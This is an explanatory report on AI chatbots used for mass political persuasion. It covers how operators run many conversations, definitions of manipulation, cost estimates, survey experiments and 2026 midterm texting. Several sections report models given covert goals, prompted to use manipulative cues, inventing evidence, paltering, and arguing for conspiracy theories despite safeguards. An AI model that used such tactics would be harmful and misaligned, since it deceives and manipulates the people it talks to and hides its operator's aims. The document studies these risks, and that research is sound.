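# Influence and manipulation when one operator runs many AI conversations

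## How one operator runs thousands of conversations

A chatbot is a program that lets people converse with a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to text. Most people know chatbots as tools they open themselves to ask a question or get help with work. The same technology lets one organisation converse with very many people at once for its own purposes. A political campaign can answer voters by text message, a shop can recommend products, and a network of fake accounts can argue on a forum. The organisation writes the instructions shared by all the conversations and sees every one of them, while each person sees only their own.

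The *operator* is the person or organisation that directs the conversations and decides their purpose. The *provider* is the company that builds or hosts the model, and a provider that runs its own chatbot is also the operator. It is hard to judge how much influence an operator gains by running many conversations, because a conversation with an AI system can measurably shift opinions, but most of the people an operator contacts may never have a conversation with the system.

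### The parts of the system

Most operators rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and get the model's reply back. The provider charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages about four characters of English. In the basic arrangement, the model stores nothing between requests, so each time a person writes, the software resends the whole conversation and the model processes it again before answering.

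Every request also includes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the person chatting normally does not see. A campaign's system prompt might name the candidate, list positions on thirty issues, set a tone, rule out some subjects and state the goal, such as learning what a voter cares about or getting her to promise to vote.

An operator with an app or a website can then wait for people to start conversations, but one with a list of phone numbers has to contact them first. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that in American campaigns a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. Convos, a company that sells this kind of service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question.

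Each reply starts a session, one continuous conversation between one person and the system. The software files each transcript under that person's number or account, so thousands of sessions can run at once without getting mixed up. It can also look up notes from last month's exchange and paste them into this month's request, which makes the system seem to the voter like a correspondent with a good memory.

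The operator learns from a single log of all the transcripts. It can sort sessions by topic, length, or whether the person clicked a link or gave money, and rewrite the system prompt accordingly. It can also randomly give half of the new sessions one set of instructions and half another, then keep whichever does better. According to NPR, campaigns already use what voters tell the bots to shape later messages. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, calls this "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". The log records replies, clicks and donations, but not what people believe a month later or how they voted, so the operator may end up with a bot that is very good at keeping people texting but at little else.

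### What older methods could not do

An advertiser can write a different version of an advertisement for each segment of an audience, but an advertisement can't answer objections. Call centre workers can answer them, but every call needs a worker, and a manager who wants a new pitch has to retrain the staff and rely on them to stick to it. Older bots were cheap because they posted the same few texts repeatedly, which made them easy to spot and useless once anybody wrote back. An AI system can answer objections as call centre workers do, at a cost closer to that of the older bots, and one edit to the system prompt changes every conversation from the next message on.

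AI models also write quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite competitive debaters and AI models argue for the same policies in text chats. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each. The models wrote 294 words per reply and started in under a second.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to treat this as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to what the person has just said. Long exchanges leave room to move someone in steps too small to notice. And nobody reviews most of the conversations, because there are too many. The lack of review is a concern for operators too. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organising and fundraising for progressive groups, told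 NPR that people can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's voice. A mistake in the shared instructions also reaches everyone the chatbot talks to.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which works on people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) objects that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard *not* to notice.

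One repair is to require that the aim be hidden, even if the influence is in plain view. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, but a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. Other philosophers drop the requirement of hiding. Some treat manipulation as trickery that gets a person to adopt a false belief or to feel unwarranted fear or excessive guilt. Others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Neither account covers both nagging and lies, so Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, though critics can fairly ask what those two methods have in common.

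An either-or definition is enough for judging chat logs. Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them, hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, while persuasion changes what someone believes or does through reasons, facts or appeals. AI researchers often draw the boundaries a little differently. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for the whole field and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what someone believes, prefers or does, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good science and shame the client in the same session.

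Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this classification into eight cues to look for in a transcript:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating a danger or inventing one
- othering and maligning, which includes unfairly blaming a group or a person
- casting doubt on what the people and institutions around someone tell them
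- casting doubt on the person's own memory or perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Suppose a voter texts a campaign that she is worried about her local hospital closing. The bot, which has introduced itself as the candidate's AI assistant, answers that the candidate voted for a rescue fund, says what the fund would cost, mentions the opponent's complaint that it would raise property taxes, and links to the vote. This is persuasion, because she knows who is talking and can check every claim. Now suppose the operator has changed the system prompt to demand a pledge tonight. The bot writes that the hospital will close within days unless people commit this evening, and that her neighbours have already done their share. The deadline is false and the bot has no information about her neighbours, so it is manipulating her through false urgency and pressure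 to conform.

A harder case is when the campaign sends the same honest first answer, word for word, from a number presented as a neutral hospital information line. The answer may contain none of the eight cues, but on the hidden-aim view it is still manipulation, because the voter has no reason to suspect that a campaign is behind it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes the same distinction for chatbots, between a stated intent to help, inform or persuade and a hidden one to upsell, retain or steer.

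In an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, counting manipulative cues gave a different result from the hidden-aim test. Participants talked about public policy with a Google model to which the researchers had given a covert goal. When the system prompt also told the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When the prompt gave it the goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, the figure was 8.8%. The share of replies with cues fell by more than two thirds, but the result of the hidden-aim test was the same for both groups because the goal was covert in both. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the researchers used another language model as the judge. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

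### Who is on the other end

Operators differ a good deal in what they let the other person know.

| Operator | Does the person know it is AI? | Who is behind it? | What it is for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | If the campaign says so | Usually, from the candidate's name | Broadly: a vote, a donation, information |
| Provider with its own chatbot | Yes | Yes | Not if the company has added an aim of its own |
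| Covert network | No | No | No |
| Fraudster | Usually not | No | Not until the money is gone |
| Seller | Often | Yes | The sale, yes; instructions to upsell or retain, rarely |

Campaigns are the most open about whom they serve, and some have mixed feelings about using the technology. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he is "personally pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters to make them feel listened to. However, the name in a text is weak evidence of who sent it. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political messages a day told NPR that she can't tell who they come from.

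A covert network hides behind personas, which are invented identities that the AI system writes under. People who argue with these personas think they are arguing with fellow citizens. Fraudsters also hide behind personas, but to make money.

The provider is an unusual operator because its users know that they are talking to an AI system and whose it is. But they can't see the system prompt or the post-training (the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text). A provider also influences other operators' conversations through the models it supplies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest rent the same models, the provider could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

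### A formula for total influence

A simple product keeps the separate parts of the question apart:

**total influence = people contacted × share who converse × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts**

*Reach* is the number of people who take part in a conversation, or the number contacted times the share who converse. Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% of them converse, giving it a reach of 10,000. That share is based on Vector Political, which told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Suppose also that each person moves 12.9 points toward the campaign's position on a 0–100 scale of agreement and keeps 15% of that shift, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they asked the people in their AI conversations again, a median of ten months later. The 10,000 people would end up about 1.9 points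 closer to the campaign's position, an average of 0.02 points across the million texted. These points measure attitudes, not votes, and the estimates of attitude change come from people who took part in paid surveys.

Any of the four terms can limit an operator. The number of *people contacted* depends on access. Phone lists are easy to get, but platforms ask for verification and remove fake accounts, so this term may well be the tightest limit for a covert network. The *share who converse* depends on attention. In the experiments, people spent a median of 14 minutes with the AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A provider hardly has this problem, because its users have already opened the app. The *effect per conversation* is limited by what people already think and how much they are willing to read. The *share that lasts* matters more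 to some operators than to others. A campaign that talks to a voter in June needs the effect to last until November, while a fraudster needs it to last only until the bank transfer.

The terms also vary by very different amounts. In the same experiments, AI moved people a little under three times as far as ordinary paid volunteers did. The share of people who converse can be a hundred times higher for a chatbot they open by choice than for a cold text message. So an operator with a mediocre model and a large willing audience may well have more influence than one with a superb model and only a list of phone numbers to text.

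The formula assumes that an effect measured on survey participants carries over to the people who answer a campaign's text. It may not, because those people are not a random sample of everyone who got the text. The formula also counts only one conversation per person. A chatbot that somebody talks to every day has many chances to influence them, and it isn't obvious whether those effects add up or level off.

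### What a conversation costs

The operator's bill for the model can be estimated from token counts. Anthropic's *Pricing* counts 10 kilobytes of web page as about 2,500 tokens, or four characters per token. At six characters per word, including the space, a 294-word reply comes to about 440 tokens. Anthropic adds that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, so this estimate uses 600. It also assumes a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and messages of 100 tokens each from the person.

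Six replies make 3,600 tokens of output. The input is larger because of the rereading. The model reads the system prompt six times, the person's first message six times, the second five times and so on, and its own first reply five times:

6 × 1,000 + (6+5+4+3+2+1) × 100 + (5+4+3+2+1) × 600 = 17,100 tokens

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheapest current model) | Claude Fable 5.2 (top general model) |
|---|---|---|
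| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.10 / $0.50 | $8 / $40 |
| Input for one conversation | $0.0017 | $0.137 |
| Output for one conversation | $0.0018 | $0.144 |
| **One conversation** | **$0.0035** | **$0.28** |
| **100,000 conversations** | **$351** | **$28,080** |

Storing the transcript between turns, which providers call caching, makes the rereading cheaper. With Fable 5.2, caching lowers the cost of the conversation to about 19 cents, provided the person answers within five minutes. A model that reasons at length before it replies would cost more. Prices have also been falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at a price a fifth lower than the previous version's. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither of these models, so it is not known how persuasive the cheap one would be.

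Human labour costs far more. At 14 minutes each, 100,000 conversations take about 23,300 hours, close to 14 years of full-time work for one person. The researchers paid their persuaders from £12 an hour for ordinary crowd workers to £140 for professional canvassers, so the total would be between £280,000 and nearly £3.3 million before bonuses. Having each worker handle several chats at once would lower the total only slightly, because six replies at the debaters' pace of 95 seconds each take up nine and a half of the 14 minutes.

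These figures exclude the software, the staff, the contact list and the messages that nobody answers. At Vector Political's rate of roughly a hundred texts per conversation, even one-cent texts would cost about a dollar, more than three times what the expensive model costs.

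## Experiments on how far one AI conversation moves people

Survey experiments provide two terms of the formula, the effect per conversation and the share of it that lasts. Nearly all of them follow the same plan. People on a paid survey site rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person either to a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, which usually chats about something else. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points.

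An effect of 10 points on such a scale means the average person ended up 10 points closer to the position the AI argued for, not that one person in ten changed sides. Some experiments instead count people, such as those who support a policy or sign a petition, and in those experiments 10 points means ten more people in every hundred.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

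### Messages, advertisements and human experts

A short written message produces much of this effect without a conversation. In *Levers*, some participants only read a 200-word message written by the same model, and it moved them about 7 points. Conversations moved people further than the message did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. So an operator who can get three people to read a message for every two who will chat would change opinion about as much in total with the message.

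Smaller studies have not found a clear advantage for conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compared seven one-shot conditions with five interactive ones and found no significant difference. However, a comparison of twelve conditions from different studies can easily miss a gap of 3 points. *Levers* made the comparison within one experiment, using the same models, so its result is probably more reliable.

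*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with persuasive videos, including real campaign ads, and found no consistent advantage for the chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 people, and found that the chatbots were more persuasive. They raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad, but that comparison is weaker because the ad had appeared as a blank page. The researchers instead used the ad's effect from their earlier experiment and adjusted for the different sample.

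Hackenburg and colleagues compared frontier models with five groups of live human persuaders, a harder test than comparing them with advertisements. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best four in most groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy issues, which the debaters chose as the ones they expected to argue best.

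| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 survey workers after four elimination rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international contests; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
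| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also open any of their old transcripts and see what the AI would have written at that point. They came back making 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. (The 4.1 in the table compares them with the AI in that experiment alone. On the same basis, their gap before coaching was 6.0.)

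The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders. Even the most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the human groups.

Some rules of the chat platform held the human persuaders back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so we can't tell from the results how an AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

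### Size, training, instructions and personal data

*Levers* tested whether an operator could make a chatbot more persuasive by paying for a bigger model, training it further, writing better instructions or giving it data about each person.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. The pattern was clear among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but it disappeared among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

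Next, the researchers tried post-training models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a given reply will shift the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights anybody can download. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from roughly 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no measurable effect on persuasiveness.

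The Llama result matters for policing covert operators. A provider can close the account of a customer who abuses its model, but it has no such control over someone who runs a small model on their own machine and has collected enough conversations to train a reward model.

Instructing the model took fewer resources and worked nearly as well. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, one of which was simply to tell the model to be as persuasive as possible. That instruction moved people 8.3 points, while telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two strategies did worse than the plain instruction. They were moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out about their experiences.

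Personalisation added the least, an average of 0.4 points. The researchers gave models people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, trained models on conversations labelled with nine demographic and political facts, and built a reward model that used all this information. No method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages either. Tailoring can only help if different groups respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that researchers have disputed this assumption.

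Who the AI is talking to may still matter. Even without a data file, a chatbot responds to what the person has just written, so the experiment measured only what the file adds. It didn't test the kind of record a provider builds up over months of a user's conversations.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades by making many fact-checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could look up, such as a cost or a research finding. In *Levers*, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. When they later compared AI with experts, the AI made around 37 claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the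 researchers could no longer detect any difference between humans and AI.

A line through 13 averages tends to look tidier than the conversations behind it, so the researchers also intervened directly. They slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, about 92 seconds per reply, and cut its messages from 294 words to about 55. Models don't obey word limits very well, so the researchers set a new target each day:

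**today's target = (debaters' average − share of conversations done × AI's average so far) ÷ share still to do**

If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words.

When the AI was held to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

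The test shows that speed and length together produce the lead. It can't separate the effect of the number of claims from that of everything else lost when messages are cut by four fifths, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did in a model that included both. No one knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case an operator could persuade them as well with padding as with evidence.

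Chen, Kalla and Le found evidence against this account. They gave their models the information prompt that had worked best in *Levers*, and overall it did no better than a plain request to persuade. GPT-5 did much worse with it, moving people 11.0 points compared with 20.4 for the plain request, and GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but those gains were small relative to the margins of error. In the transcripts, how far people moved was unrelated to explicit sources and numbers but strongly related to suggestions to act, such as phoning a representative. The causation could easily run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already being persuaded. The drop for the GPT models is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. Telling a model to use facts therefore doesn't always make it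 more persuasive, even if the number of claims predicts a good deal of the persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments.

### True and false claims

In *Levers*, a model with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. However, the methods that made the AI more persuasive generally also made it less accurate:

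- The information prompt cut GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.
- The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made about 13 points fewer accurate claims than the older one.
- The reward model cost the open models 2 points of accuracy.
- In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model told to keep producing evidence presumably runs short of good evidence at some point and then makes false claims.

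People hardly notice when a conversation partner makes false claims. In the expert comparison, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling they had learned something just as often as true ones did. This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, because people who talk to a fact-heavy chatbot think they are weighing evidence, but they can't check it mid-chat, and the operator may not have checked it either.

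Conspiracy theories are a sharper test because the AI can argue for something almost certainly false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. All three have since helped apply the method to theories that are still developing (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also increase belief. They had 3,996 Americans each name a theory they were unsure about, then talk to a model that argued for or against it. The first three trials used GPT-4o.

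| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after AI argued for the theory | Belief after AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Despite its safeguards, the ordinary version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them. In both of these trials, people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative than did people who heard the case against it.

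A single instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and barely weakened the debunking. In 15% of conversations, the model failed to make the case for the theory using accurate facts and often ended up arguing against it. When it did make the case, it still had 64% of the ordinary version's effect, because it could choose true but suggestive facts and leave out the context. Researchers call this paltering, and a fact-checker who goes claim by claim would find little to mark as false.

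The fourth trial used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all raised belief, by 16 to 23 points. Of the three, Gemini had the highest share of false claims (89%) and raised belief the least, while Claude had the lowest share (41%) and raised it the most, which again suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Providers can evidently build a model that resists this use, though the providers of the other three models had not done so.

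After the first trial, a second chat reversed the damage by rebutting the false claims one by one, and belief fell to 6 points below where it had started. However, the same researchers who had arranged the deception delivered that correction within minutes, and an operator spreading a falsehood has no reason to send one. The sample also leaves out committed believers and firm sceptics, who may be harder to move in either direction.

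### Votes, signatures and money

Opinions about candidates move less than opinions about policies, at least when the candidates are famous. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the top two candidates in a national election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American part had 2,306 participants, and the chatbot was told to be respectful and rely on facts. Brewminate reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved almost 4 points towards her on a 0–100 scale, while Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump. It puts the average shift in Canada and Poland at 10 points.

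Scientific American reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Voters had heard about Trump and Harris for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelics, which would explain the larger shift. The bots again got facts wrong. According to the paper's summary, given in Rand (2025), *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show how many people voted differently.

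*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition, but by only 8 pence on average.

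The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. The information prompt was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. The experiments could have missed a moderate correlation because they compared so few versions and the signature rates were so close together. Still, a ranking of chatbots by how much they change opinions is a poor guide to which one will produce action.

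The AI shifted opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This helps a campaign, since its own supporters are easier to find and more likely to reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professionals at raising money. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, to raise money for the same charity by text chat. After each conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that earlier work had found useful for prompting action. The canvassers normally work face to face, though, and giving away a pound just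 received from a researcher is easier than committing to a monthly direct debit.

The fourth trial by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found a gap between belief and behaviour, this time with conspiracy theories. Participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share of participants who would post in support of the theory by 24 points. Promoting the theory had far less effect on posts, even with the models that raised private belief by 20 points or more. People may be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they privately find plausible. Participants didn't publish their posts, because the researchers thought it unethical to spread the theories.

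### How fast the effect fades

One month after the first *Levers* experiment, people still showed 36–42% of the original shift. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found a slower decline in the United States, where 57% of the chatbot's effect on an index of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. The effect of a three-minute video by a teacher faded at about the same rate.

The 15% in the formula's worked example comes from a September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues with people who had talked to AI or human experts. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from several points to 1.5. The effect on donations had disappeared: when people received a new pound about four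 and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the control group.

The estimate of 1.9 points remaining is uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.3, so the AI may have kept anywhere from 3% to about a quarter of its effect. The researchers also hadn't planned this follow-up in advance, unlike the main experiments. Still, a small effect after ten months helps answer the common objection that people in survey experiments just tell researchers what they want to hear, since few people would keep doing that for so long.

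A conversation in the last week before an election should therefore help a campaign far more than one in the spring. None of these follow-ups tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### What paid participants can show

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that the conversations caused the shifts. Few people dropped out once a conversation had started, and in the expert comparison the AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups by age, politics and other traits. The results may not apply to people unlike these participants, who had joined a survey site, received about £12 an hour in the British studies, and agreed to have a conversation before they knew its topic. They then stayed for a median of 14 minutes with the AI or human experts.

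Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, which if anything should have made them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the intent to persuade reduces the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people of a bias against their party reduced persuasion by 28%. An operator who hides its aim might therefore persuade people more than the *Nature* study found, if it can get them to talk to its chatbot.

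Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested that last condition. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with a bot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages, which is very close to the rate Vector Political reports for its texts. They also compared transcripts and found that the people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than the survey participants.

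The researchers then estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how the operator finds people, and that a video advertisement costs $100. This comparison depends almost entirely on their assumption that the chatbot would work exactly as well outside the survey as in it, while the advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts they asked about advertisements, and the median guess was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot is several times more expensive even if it loses none of its effect outside the survey.

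Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of these experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people see the content. The one long test in ordinary use supports his argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations had far less effect than chatbots do in surveys. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They think even this may be an upper limit, because people are more willing to answer a university than a campaign.

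## AI text conversations with voters in the 2026 US midterms

Ahead of the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns used AI systems to hold text conversations with voters. Unlike survey experiments, these campaigns had to get strangers to notice a text from a politician and decide to answer it.

Political texting expanded in 2020, when candidates couldn't easily meet voters in person, and it kept growing as people gave up landlines and stopped opening the door to canvassers. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR he expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026. Voters have responded by ignoring them. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, phone makers such as Apple have also added filters that can keep these texts out of the main inbox. Firms that sell AI texting hope people will pay more attention to a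 message they can answer.

### The firms and their clients

Convos, the most visible of these firms, loads a candidate's biography, positions and events into its system, texts a list of voters and uses AI to answer those who reply. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, told NPR that the bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many.

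Accounts differ on whether a human or an AI sends the first text. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a human writes and sends it in almost all cases, but Campaigns & Elections describes the Convos agent as sending the "starter texts" itself. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since a person who approves one sentence for a million phones has little individual contact with the people who receive it.

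The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes a message that offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant". More than 1.1 million people received texts, and over 10,000 responded. The assistant reportedly used only data from Defend Our Courts. This may reduce the number of invented answers, but a bot that uses only one side's data can give accurate answers and still omit the other side's arguments.

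Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control what outside groups did. So a bot that discusses a candidate's record may have an operator the candidate doesn't direct.

Akillion sells what its chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, calls a "trained AI employee" that can discuss police reform, education or taxes. With the texting company Subtext, it offers IONCandidate, which answers in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive or complex conversations to staff. Subtext advertises that the product needs no staff training or manual oversight. If staff don't monitor the conversations, they may see only the ones the software passes on and miss bad answers in the rest.

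Vector Political provides the most detailed figures on replies, but NPR names none of its clients. The firms say clients prefer to stay anonymous, partly to protect their methods and partly because nobody knows how the public will react. People in the industry told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster, which Wilson put down to Democrats' worries about its effects on jobs and the environment. Yet the users who have spoken publicly include Defend Our Courts and Ace Parsi, the Democratic candidate in West Virginia. Clients' preference for anonymity may explain this mismatch. Parsi told CBS News that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, which also proposed blocking new data centres that lacked local support.

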